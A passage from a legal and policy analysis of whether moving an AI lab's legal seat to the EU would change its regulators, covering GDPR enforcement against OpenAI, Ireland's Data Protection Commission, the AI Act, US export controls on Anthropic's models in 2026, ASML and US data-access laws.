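OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 is the clearest case of officials using a lab's legal form to influence its safety policy. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had authority over the nonprofit at the top of OpenAI because its legal seat was in Delaware. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority over it because it also had a presence in California. In September 2025, Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs in the 2026 suit, asked both to reject the plan.

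Besides the duties to give notice and hold regular meetings, the two attorneys general obtained a promise that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require the business to reduce a model's risks, and can stop a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Neither attorney general can stop a release directly, so the promise depends on the committee's willingness to use its power.

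In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. After the deal, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had told Bonta the company wouldn't threaten to leave if the state sued.

Such a threat would have been hard to carry out. OpenAI would have had to move its management and charitable assets, and many researchers might have refused to follow. Bonta might also have claimed authority over assets the charity had built up in California. In addition, the Japanese investor SoftBank could cut its investment by billions of dollars if the restructuring wasn't finished by the end of the year. That deadline gave both officials leverage that didn't depend on where OpenAI was registered.

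California's role continued after the deal. ArcaMax reports that in May 2026 a coalition wrote to Bonta about alleged self-dealing at OpenAI, citing a section of the state's Corporations Code on how a nonprofit can approve such transactions. OpenAI could reply that the Foundation is a Delaware corporation and that Delaware's rules govern its directors. The legal seat could therefore decide the outcome of a dispute about who may approve a deal inside the company.

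A European country could gain similar power over a lab if a charity controlled the lab and moved there, but no charity controls Anthropic.

### What an office already provides

In April 2024 Commission officials searched the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, as part of an investigation into foreign subsidies. They asked for employees' emails stored on servers in China. Nuctech objected that Chinese law forbade it to hand them over, but in August the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the Commission's demand.

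The Commission asked Nuctech's European subsidiaries for information held in China, where their parent company had its seat. Competition law, which also allows searches, might let it make the same kind of request to an American lab's Munich office. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models don't let the Commission search the office, and a European seat wouldn't change that. Data protection authorities and the police can search local premises whatever the parent company's nationality.

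A European seat wouldn't necessarily bring any senior managers within reach of European courts or governments either. An Irish company normally needs at least one director who lives in the European Economic Area, but it can buy a €25,000 bond instead. If Fernlab re-registered in Dublin, its chief executive could stay in San Francisco. An Irish court could disqualify its directors or dissolve the company, but these are drastic measures against a company whose models many Europeans use.

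An EU seat would give authorities a reliable address for legal papers, which would have helped the Greek officials who couldn't deliver their fine to Clearview. But Anthropic's Irish subsidiary already provides such an address, so for Anthropic this advantage would be small.

### Employees on the board

In some EU countries, employees choose or recommend members of a company's board. These rules normally apply to companies registered in the country, so they would be a real effect of moving the seat. How much they would change depends on the country:

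| Country | Minimum size | What employees get |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | More than 500 employees in Germany | A third of the supervisory board, or half if there are more than 2,000 |
| France | 1,000 employees in France or 5,000 worldwide | One or two directors |
| Netherlands | 100 employees in the Netherlands, a works council and €16 million in capital | The works council can recommend up to a third of the supervisory board |
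| Ireland | None for private companies | No seats |

A lab with 300 people in Munich and thousands in California would have no board seats for employees under the German rules, which count only employees in Germany. The Netherlands exempts the holding companies of international groups that have most of their employees abroad. Of these four countries, only France would be likely to require employee directors at a lab that kept most of its staff in America.

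Works councils don't depend on where the company has its seat. Employees in Germany can elect one at any workplace with at least five permanent staff, even if the owner is American. The council has a say in matters such as software that monitors employees, but not in whether the company releases a model. Employee directors could vote on a release if it came to the board, but they would represent the staff and might side with the company against a regulator.

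### A government's right to bring a claim

A European government would gain standing to bring one kind of legal claim. Under international law, a state can bring a claim on behalf of its nationals, including its companies, when another state mistreats them. In the *Barcelona Traction* case (1970), Belgium tried to claim against Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a company registered in Canada. The International Court of Justice held that the right to claim for the company belonged to Canada. If Anthropic, PBC were an Irish company, Ireland could therefore bring a claim for it against the United States, but Germany could not do so just because Germans owned its shares.

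This right would have been of little use in June 2026. Anthropic would normally have had to try the American courts first, and the International Court could hear the case only if the United States had agreed to its jurisdiction, for example in a treaty. Such cases take years, and the order lasted 18 days. A European seat would also bring the company under the EU's blocking statute, which forbids European companies from obeying certain foreign laws. But neither that statute nor an Irish claim would stop officials in Washington from giving orders to people in San Francisco.

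## Can a seat in one EU country weaken the other EU governments?

If a company bases its European business in one member state, some EU laws give the other governments less power over it than over a company with no base in the EU. The host country's authorities take the lead on data protection and on many rules for online services. This depends on where the company has an establishment, not on where its parent is registered. OpenAI, whose legal seat stayed in Delaware, escaped a €15 million Italian fine in 2026 because it had a subsidiary in Dublin.

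### One authority instead of thirty

If Fernlab has users all over Europe but no establishment there, every national data protection authority can investigate and fine it under the GDPR for what it does to people in that authority's country. Once Fernlab has a main establishment in Dublin, it answers chiefly to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) about anything that affects people in several countries. Lawyers call this the one-stop-shop. It spares companies from contradictory orders, and the authority in charge can enforce its decisions against at least the part of the company in its own country.

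The other authorities keep some power. The DPC must show them its draft decisions. If they object and the DPC doesn't accept the objection, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the authorities sit, settles the dispute with a binding vote. Each authority can also deal with purely local cases.

In an emergency, any authority can impose provisional measures in its own territory for up to three months. Norway did this in July 2023, when it banned Meta from tracking Norwegians on Facebook and Instagram for targeted advertising without their consent. That October the Board told the DPC to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area. So a small country can force the lead authority to act, but it needs the Board's support to get more than a short local ban.

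### What counts as a main establishment

In 2023 the French data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board whether a company's European headquarters was automatically its main establishment. The Board answered no in its *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024). The headquarters qualifies only if it decides why and how the company uses personal data and has the power to get those decisions carried out. If people outside the EU make the decisions, the company has no main establishment and the one-stop-shop doesn't apply.

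The Board supported this reading with the law's history. Under the Commission's first draft of the GDPR, a company could have had a main establishment in the EU even if it took none of these decisions there, but legislators removed that wording. The company has to prove where it takes its decisions, and the authorities can challenge its account.

Re-registering Fernlab, Inc. in Dublin would therefore not pass the test if managers in San Francisco still decided what to do with Europeans' chats. A Dublin subsidiary that made those decisions itself would pass, even with a parent in Delaware. Kugler's plan for a European seat alongside the existing American operation could leave a lab answering to every national authority, which would suit those governments.

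The GDPR also lets the authority where a company has its *single* EU establishment take the lead, and the Board's opinion doesn't cover that situation. A lab with only one European office might therefore qualify for the one-stop-shop without showing that anyone there makes significant decisions.

### How an Irish subsidiary undid an Italian fine

OpenAI formed its Irish company on 24 March 2023, six days before Italy's order against ChatGPT. The DPC recognised the company as an establishment only on 15 February 2024, according to the Rome court that heard OpenAI's challenge to the fine (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). By then the Garante, the Italian authority, had been running formal proceedings against OpenAI for 20 days. It adopted its decision that November and announced it in December.

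The case began with a bug on 20 March 2023 that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats and may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The Garante found that OpenAI hadn't reported the breach to it. It also upheld its 2023 objections about transparency, the legal basis for training and age checks.

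The Garante also penalised OpenAI over a public information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023. OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought space in two newspapers without first agreeing the content with the Garante. As well as the €15 million fine, the Garante ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate".

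Because Ireland had taken over as lead authority, the Garante divided the case. It sent Ireland the files on ongoing infringements and kept the files on infringements it considered finished before 15 February 2024. It argued that there was no lead authority when OpenAI committed the earlier infringements, so each country could act for itself.

On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision. It considered only whether Italy could still punish OpenAI, not whether OpenAI had broken the law. The judge relied on the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), under which the lead role can pass to another country until an authority has made a final decision, and pending cases move with it. The Garante argued that the opinion was only about continuing infringements. But the judge concluded that the Board hadn't meant to leave out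 finished infringements, because it had written that the question "mainly" concerned continuing ones.

The judge also found the Garante's approach impractical, because a court would have to examine each infringement in detail just to find out which authority could deal with it. Other countries' authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, argue that this leaves some conduct that no authority can punish. Ireland gets its authority from OpenAI's Irish establishment, so they doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before the establishment existed. Their example is DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek got an establishment recognised a month before the first fine, all those cases would have to stop, and the new lead authority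 might be unable to continue them.

The judge's reading fits the Board's opinion fairly well, since the Board wrote that every pending case transfers and that the new lead authority can use the evidence already collected. The Board assumed that the new authority could finish these cases, but it didn't explain how it would do so when the conduct had already ended. The EU Court of Justice may eventually have to decide that question. The Garante said in March that it needed to see the court's reasoning before considering an appeal, and there has been no public sign of one since.

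The Board warned authorities about companies that move artificially to get a different regulator. A new establishment has to be real and lasting. OpenAI formed its Irish company ten months before the Garante opened formal proceedings, so it probably wasn't trying to defeat this fine. But a company that opened a genuine office for that purpose could use the same argument.

Italy's authority was the only one in Europe to issue a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states had also opened investigations. An official from one other country said its decision was ready, but it never appeared. The same article suggests that the investigations helped push OpenAI and other labs to set up in Europe, a step that then took the cases away from those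 authorities.

### Does Ireland go easy on its tech companies?

Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and the country depends on them for jobs and tax. Critics suspect that this makes it a lenient regulator. The government has sided with one of these companies, Apple, in a tax dispute. In 2016 the Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. Ireland challenged the order in court, even though the money would go to Ireland, and lost in 2024.

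Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is independent of the government, but it prefers talking with companies to punishing them. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss products with the DPC before launch. The DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services this way between 2021 and 2025, according to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

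Some of these talks had large effects. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta began the training almost a year later, with clearer notices, an easier way to object and measures to remove identifying details. In August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, xAI's chatbot. X agreed to stop. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that no lead authority had used such powers over AI before.

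However, X's promise covered only posts from about three months of that year, and the DPC later opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training on Europeans' posts. In February 2026 it opened another, into sexualised images that Grok had apparently made of real people, including children (Data Protection Commission, 2026). In November, after the DPC objected, X stopped training on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had collected (EconoTimes, *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, 2026).

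On 4 December the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read, after the DPC told them this would break the law. The *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) doesn't name the companies, so outsiders will find it hard to check whether they stick to that decision.

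The DPC's record on formal decisions is weaker. It made Meta and LinkedIn change how they train AI on users' data but has not found either company's training lawful, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. The companies can therefore continue training while the main legal question is unresolved. Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'* reports that the DPC imposed fines of about €530.8 million in 2025. Of that, €530 million came from one case, over TikTok's transfers of data to China. That inquiry took more than three and a half years. After a court ruling, the DPC is now reconsidering the transfer ban it imposed with the fine, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

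Other countries have had to push the DPC to be stricter. In December 2020 it proposed fining WhatsApp at most €50 million, but after the Board intervened, the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. In July 2022 it proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States. The Board insisted on one, and in 2023 the DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion. Critics of the DPC are also concerned that its newest commissioner, Niamh Sweeney, used to be a lobbyist for Meta.

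However, Ireland's DPC has imposed more in GDPR fines than any other authority, over €4 billion since 2018. Tougher authorities aren't always more successful. Italy fined OpenAI but lost in court, and in the same month a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon because the regulator hadn't properly assessed fault and proportionality. Ireland looks slow to punish AI companies but fairly willing to stop them from using data in new ways. That helps users, but it produces few rulings that other companies have to follow.

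### The country-of-origin rule

The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 sets a similar rule for online services, known as the country-of-origin rule. The member state where a provider is established supervises its services, and the other member states generally may not restrict them. Exceptions include copyright and consumer contracts.

For example, a 2021 Austrian law required large communication platforms, including foreign ones, to handle complaints about illegal content and publish regular reports. Google, Meta and TikTok argued that their Irish companies didn't have to obey it. The Austrian regulator, KommAustria, disagreed, and the dispute reached the EU Court of Justice as *Google Ireland v. KommAustria*.

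In November 2023 the Court sided with the companies. A member state can't impose general rules on a category of online services based in other member states, because providers would then have to follow up to 27 sets of rules instead of one. It can act only against a particular service, for reasons such as public security, health or consumer protection. Normally it must first ask the home country to act, and it must then notify the Commission.

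If Fernlab Ireland provides a chatbot from Dublin, Austria therefore can't apply a general Austrian law on chatbots to it in the fields that the directive covers. If Fernlab, Inc. provides the same chatbot directly from California, the directive doesn't protect it and Austria can apply its law. Again, the parent's seat makes no difference. A provider is established where it actually does business, so a registered address in Dublin wouldn't be enough by itself to gain the directive's protection. Austria's state secretary invited Anthropic to Europe in 2026, but if a lab accepted the invitation and settled in another member state, Austria could end up with less power over it than if it had provided its services from the United States.

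The Digital Services Act keeps the idea of one responsible country, but a company can't escape regulation by having no presence in the EU. A provider with an EU establishment answers to the country of its main establishment, and one without answers to the country where it has appointed a legal representative. If it has neither, it faces more regulators, because every member state can pursue it, although they have to coordinate so that it isn't punished twice for the same thing.

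The Irish media regulator enforces this law against companies based in Dublin. X challenged how the regulator handles user complaints, arguing that it had exceeded its powers, and lost in the High Court (The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026)).

The Commission alone enforces the extra duties on the largest services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Frustration with Ireland's record under the GDPR was one reason for this. ChatGPT now faces these duties too, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026), so OpenAI's choice of Dublin matters less for enforcing them than it did for the Italian fine.

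### Why the country matters less under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the European Commission itself supervises all general-purpose models, so a lab can't choose a more lenient national regulator for its models by basing itself in Dublin instead of Paris.

| Law | Lab with its main establishment in Ireland | Lab with no establishment in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Ireland leads, and the others can object or act urgently | Every national authority |
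| E-Commerce Directive | Ireland, with exceptions for particular services | The directive gives no protection from national laws |
| Digital Services Act | Ireland, and the Commission for the largest services | The representative's country, or all of them if there is no representative, and the Commission for the largest services |
| AI Act (general-purpose models) | The Commission | The Commission |

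National authorities still supervise many AI systems, such as a recruitment tool that another company builds on Fernlab's model. But each authority can act in its own market, so there is no lead country to choose.

### France and Mistral

A government that can't supervise a lab can still try to get easier rules for it. The best-known example is from the last weeks of the AI Act negotiations in 2023, when France opposed binding duties for foundation models, which the Act calls general-purpose models. France's leading AI company, Mistral, was about seven months old at the time.

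In November France, Germany and Italy proposed that the companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The European Parliament wanted binding rules, and a negotiating session broke up early over the disagreement.

Mistral had good connections to the French state. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised the company, owned shares in it, and campaigned publicly against strict rules for AI models. The state investment bank, Bpifrance, had invested in Mistral's first funding round. Thierry Breton, a former French minister who was then the EU's industry commissioner, accused Mistral of defending its business rather than the public interest.

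Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, replied that the company supported regulating products, but not the models underneath them. He argued that if the makers of a medical chatbot had to prove it was safe, they would demand safe models from their suppliers. O denied having a conflict of interest. The French government also said the danger lay in how people used AI, not in the technology itself. President Emmanuel Macron added that Europe shouldn't regulate things it would then no longer produce.

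These arguments are reasonable, and a government could have believed them without Mistral's influence. Germany and Italy supported the same position, although Germany had its own model developer, Aleph Alpha, to consider. Suspicion grew in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Members of the European Parliament complained that they had heard a lot about protecting a European champion, and that a large American company would now benefit.

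France got only part of what it wanted. The Act imposes binding duties on models, but it exempts open-source models from some of them. It also reserves the strictest duties for models above a training threshold that probably only OpenAI's GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini had reached at the time.

The EU's voting rules limit what a home government can do for its lab. Blocking a law in the Council, where member states vote, normally takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together have about 47%, but they need a fourth country. If Anthropic moved to Paris, France would have a new reason to defend the company in the Council, but would still have to persuade at least three other governments to help block a law.

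## Would a seat in the EU free a lab from orders of the US government?

A seat in the EU would do little to free a lab from US government orders. American export rules apply to software and technology that is in or comes from the United States, whoever owns it. If Anthropic had been an Irish company in June 2026 but kept its models on American servers, the Commerce Department could have sent it the same order. A lab that trained and ran its models only in Europe would be harder for the US government to stop, but it would probably still need American chips and employ Americans. US laws on access to data can also cover a European company that does business in the United States.

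### The law behind the June order

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, its main law for controlling exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations.

BIS usually controls an item by adding it to a public list. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. BIS has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic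 “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). But the breadth of the letter to Anthropic, which covered foreigners everywhere, had no precedent.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible, or why a rule about a few countries justified restricting people from all countries.

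Anthropic needed a licence for four kinds of transaction. For Fernlab, they would look like this:

- **Export:** Fernlab sends a copy of its model from California to Dublin.
- **Re-export:** Fernlab Ireland sends that copy on to Berlin.
- **In-country transfer:** Fernlab Ireland gives the copy to another company in Ireland.
- **Deemed export:** Fernlab shows controlled technology to a French engineer in San Francisco. American law treats this as an export to France, unless the engineer is a permanent resident of the United States.

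A European seat could make such an order more awkward for the lab. The regulations also count a company as a foreign person if it is neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there. If Fernlab's parent became an Irish company, Fernlab might need a licence to send the parent a copy of the group's own model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies in June to check whether their foreign affiliates could use the two models, even indirectly.

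BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists what the rules cover:

- everything in the United States
- everything of US origin, wherever it is now
- foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, software or technology
- certain foreign products made directly with specified American technology or software

None of these categories depends on where the owner is registered. Published software is mostly exempt, so the rules generally don't cover the weights of a model that anyone can download.

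The set share is usually 25%, or 10% for products going to a few countries such as Iran. Suppose Fernlab Ireland writes a program worth €10 million that contains €2 million of controlled American software, or 20%. The rules would apply if it sent the program to Iran, but not if it sent it to Japan. For some items, including certain encryption technology, the rules apply if there is any American content.

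### Is using a model over the internet an export?

When someone in Germany asks Claude a question, the model's weights stay on the server and only text crosses the border. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control:

- **The weights.** These are the technology itself, so they fit export law best. But ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who might fix the problem.
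- **The answers.** The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon could qualify.
- **Access to the running model.** This is the broadest theory and the hardest to support, because export controls haven't traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software online.

The June letter treated access itself as an export. Mayer Brown notes that BIS opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 had suggested otherwise. Under the old position, the law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company could keep software on an American server and let foreigners use it from abroad, as long as they couldn't download it and didn't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

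Congress seems to have had the same understanding. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House would have had little reason to pass the bill if BIS already had that power. The bill's main purpose was to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips through the cloud, but *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, suggests it could also change how BIS interprets its powers over AI models.

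For foreigners inside the United States, the government has a further difficulty because a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release if it doesn't reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review uses the same point against the theory about answers, since the letter named two models rather than particular answers, and an answer can't be released before the model gives it.

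Commerce could reply that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. The regulations don't treat giving a foreigner the runnable version as a deemed export, even though such reconstruction is possible. The comparison is good but imperfect, because Anthropic has complained that Chinese labs distil its models. Even so, distillation is a reason to limit customers who send suspiciously many questions, and it doesn't explain why a Canadian lawyer can't use the model at all.

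One customer, an American company called Legion LegalTech with developers in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that no export classification covered access to models in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left little for the judge to cancel. Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) suggests that other companies might also get faster results by cooperating than by suing.

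In November BIS issued a rule that requires licences for chips in data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to a lot of computing power. Wiley's lawyers think this narrows the old position on remote use without overturning it. The rule also removed the Biden administration's classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS would therefore probably have to send another letter or write a new rule to stop a particular model.

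It is hard to predict which model the government might restrict. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts two possible policies. The government could restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other available models don't. Or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, which might include nearly every leading model. Anthropic's defence in June, that other models could find the same software flaws, works only under the narrower policy.

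Commerce's argument that access is an export looks weak under the existing rules, but a company that gets such a letter will usually obey it. People who wilfully break export law can go to prison for up to 20 years. The 2018 Act also exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual court review. Fernlab's managers in San Francisco would face the same risks even if the company were registered in Dublin.

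### Was the order a "kill switch" aimed at Europe?

Many European politicians called the order a "kill switch", meaning that Washington could turn off technology Europe depends on. The French MP Philippe Latombe said the order disproved the claim that the US government would never order such a disruption. Politicians who rarely agree drew similar conclusions. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S."

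Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks they misread the order. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) cites reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans. When Anthropic refused, the officials needed a law that would take effect immediately, and export control was the strongest available. Because export law applies to foreign persons, the order did too.

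He finds that the alternatives would have worked less well. The president's emergency economic powers require a declared national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly for making companies produce things. No American agency can recall an AI model as the Food and Drug Administration can recall a medicine. Treating foreigners differently also had a precedent from the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely.

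Christakis criticises the order's secrecy and the lack of notice to allies, and thinks nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. Under the order's terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a French expert protecting a hospital's network lost access.

His best evidence is that Americans lost the models too, but on 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which also exempted those organisations' foreign employees. A German working for an American bank in the group could therefore use the model four days before the controls ended for everyone else. HSF Kramer sees a wider US policy of seeking full access to AI for the government while limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced models.

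American officials have mostly described the order as a response to Anthropic's behaviour. Two days after the order, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and said that Anthropic became subject to them within two hours of refusing to withdraw the model (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

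Officials have an interest in blaming the company, but these statements fit Christakis's view that Europe wasn't the target. They also make the order look like a way to discipline labs. A European seat wouldn't help much against that, since the government could do the same to an Irish company with servers in Texas. It wouldn't help much either if Washington did want to keep its best models from foreigners, since an Irish lab would itself be foreign.

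### Three versions of a European Fernlab

If Fernlab put a new Irish company, Fernlab plc, at the top of the group, the US government's power over its models would depend mainly on where the group trained and stored them.

#### Models trained and hosted in the United States

The Commerce Department would send its letter to the American subsidiary that runs the servers. The regulations cover everything in the United States, so Irish ownership would not exempt the subsidiary. Its staff would have to obey or risk prosecution, and customers in Munich would lose access to the model, as they did in June.

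Fernlab could argue that a model isn't an item under the regulations, or that remote use isn't an export. No court has settled either point. But Anthropic could have made the same arguments as a Delaware company, and an Irish parent might have fewer constitutional arguments. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no free speech rights under the US Constitution. The American subsidiary would keep its own rights.

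#### Weights already in Europe

Now suppose Fernlab trained the model in Texas but copied the weights to its own servers in Dublin before any order arrived. The weights would still be of US origin. If a model counts as an item, BIS could require a licence to send the copy to Berlin or give it to another Irish company.

But American officials couldn't switch off the servers in Dublin. The model would keep running until someone at Fernlab stopped it, so Commerce would have to pressure people and companies within its reach. It could threaten to prosecute managers in San Francisco. It could also put Fernlab plc on the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people who can't receive certain US items without a licence. After the United States put the Chinese company Huawei on this list in 2019, Google stopped supplying its apps for Huawei's new phones.

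The Entity List is meant for foreign companies, so becoming an Irish company would expose Fernlab's parent to a threat it didn't face in Delaware. The US government hasn't tried any of this against a European AI lab. It is also unclear whether answering a German customer's question from a server in Dublin would count as a re-export.

#### Trained and hosted only in Europe

A model that Fernlab trains in Europe isn't in the United States and probably isn't of US origin. The regulations would cover it only if it contained enough controlled American software or technology, or if BIS had a rule for foreign models made with American technology. A French lab that wrote its own code would have a good case that its model wasn't covered, but a lab that had moved from California would have a weaker case because its engineers would probably bring code and training methods with them. Nobody knows how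 BIS would calculate the American share of a model's value.

Using American chips doesn't by itself bring the model under the current rules, though the chips remain controlled. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have covered some models trained abroad on advanced chips. The government never enforced it and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, but it could write a similar rule. An American headquarters can also make it easier for a lab to buy chips. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips in five countries, including Brazil and Singapore, but exempts qualifying buyers with an American headquarters or parent, according to Morrison Foerster.

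American employees of a European lab are still subject to US export regulations, which restrict certain activities of "U.S. persons" anywhere in the world, such as helping to spread missiles or chemical weapons, according to the copy on CustomsMobile. In October 2022 BIS applied restrictions of this kind to Americans who helped Chinese factories make advanced chips. BIS has no general rule against Americans training AI models in Europe. If it wrote one, a lab in Munich might have to either lose its American engineers or ask the US government for a licence.

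### ASML

Although ASML is Dutch, it has to follow American export rules. It makes lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and is the only maker of the most advanced kind. Some of its machines contain American parts, including light sources that an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego.

From 2019, the Dutch government, under American pressure, kept ASML from sending its most advanced machines to China. In September 2023 it began to require licences for some less advanced ones. The United States went further in October 2023, announcing that two older types of ASML machine would need an American licence to be sent to certain advanced Chinese chip factories, even if they contained hardly any American parts. ASML complied, and in September 2024 the Dutch government added those machines to its own controls and took over the licensing.

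The American regulations give other governments a reason to adopt similar controls. If this kind of machine contains any American content, exporting it for advanced chip production falls under US rules, unless the country it comes from has the machine on its own control list (BIS). The Dutch government therefore regained control of licensing by adopting much the same restriction. It could then decide individual cases, but its policy still followed Washington's.

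American rules also affected ASML's staff. After BIS restricted the work of US persons in October 2022, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it worked out what the rules meant.

ASML complied even though it had more bargaining power than most AI labs would have, since nobody else could supply its best machines. The comparison is less useful for a lab in the third version of Fernlab, because ASML's machines contain American parts, while a model trained in Europe might not contain any American technology. But such a lab would still need chips, and the US government could threaten to withhold them.

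### Orders to hand over data

The US government can also order a company to give it customers' data. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers of communication and cloud services to obey valid orders for data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is stored abroad. Congress passed the act after Microsoft refused to give investigators emails it kept in Ireland. Investigators normally need a warrant from a judge to read the contents of messages.

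The act can cover a foreign company that has enough contact with the United States, according to a 2019 US Justice Department paper. How much contact is enough depends on the facts. Fernlab plc would almost certainly have enough if it ran an office in San Francisco and sold to millions of Americans, but a small German lab with a few American customers might not.

Having a European parent company could still make it harder for the US government to obtain a lab's data. An American parent can usually get data from its Irish subsidiary because it controls the subsidiary, but an American subsidiary may have no way to get data from its Irish parent. If Fernlab plc kept Europeans' chats in Dublin and gave its American staff no access to them, an order to the American subsidiary alone might not reach the chats. Investigators would then need to show that an American court had power over the parent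 itself.

In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate committee under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French public bodies' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. He added that no such transfer had ever happened. His answer concerned a company with an American parent, so it doesn't show what would happen to one with its seat in Europe.

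The German interior ministry commissioned a legal opinion from the University of Cologne, which became public in late 2025. According to the opinion, American law can reach even purely European companies if they have relevant business in the United States, and control over data matters more than its location. The opinion adds that a provider could encrypt data so that the provider itself couldn't read it, but might get into trouble in an American court if it locked itself out of evidence it had a duty to preserve. Encryption is also less useful for a chatbot than for stored files, because the model normally needs readable text to answer.

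A Canadian case shows how a court can order a company with a European seat to hand over data stored abroad. In September 2025 an Ontario judge refused to cancel a police order for customer data that the French cloud company OVHcloud kept on servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud, which had a Canadian subsidiary, objected that French law forbade it to hand over the data outside official channels. The case didn't involve American law, but the argument about control was similar.

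Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States and compel service providers to help. A special court approves the programme's general rules each year but doesn't issue a warrant for each target. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include many businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications.

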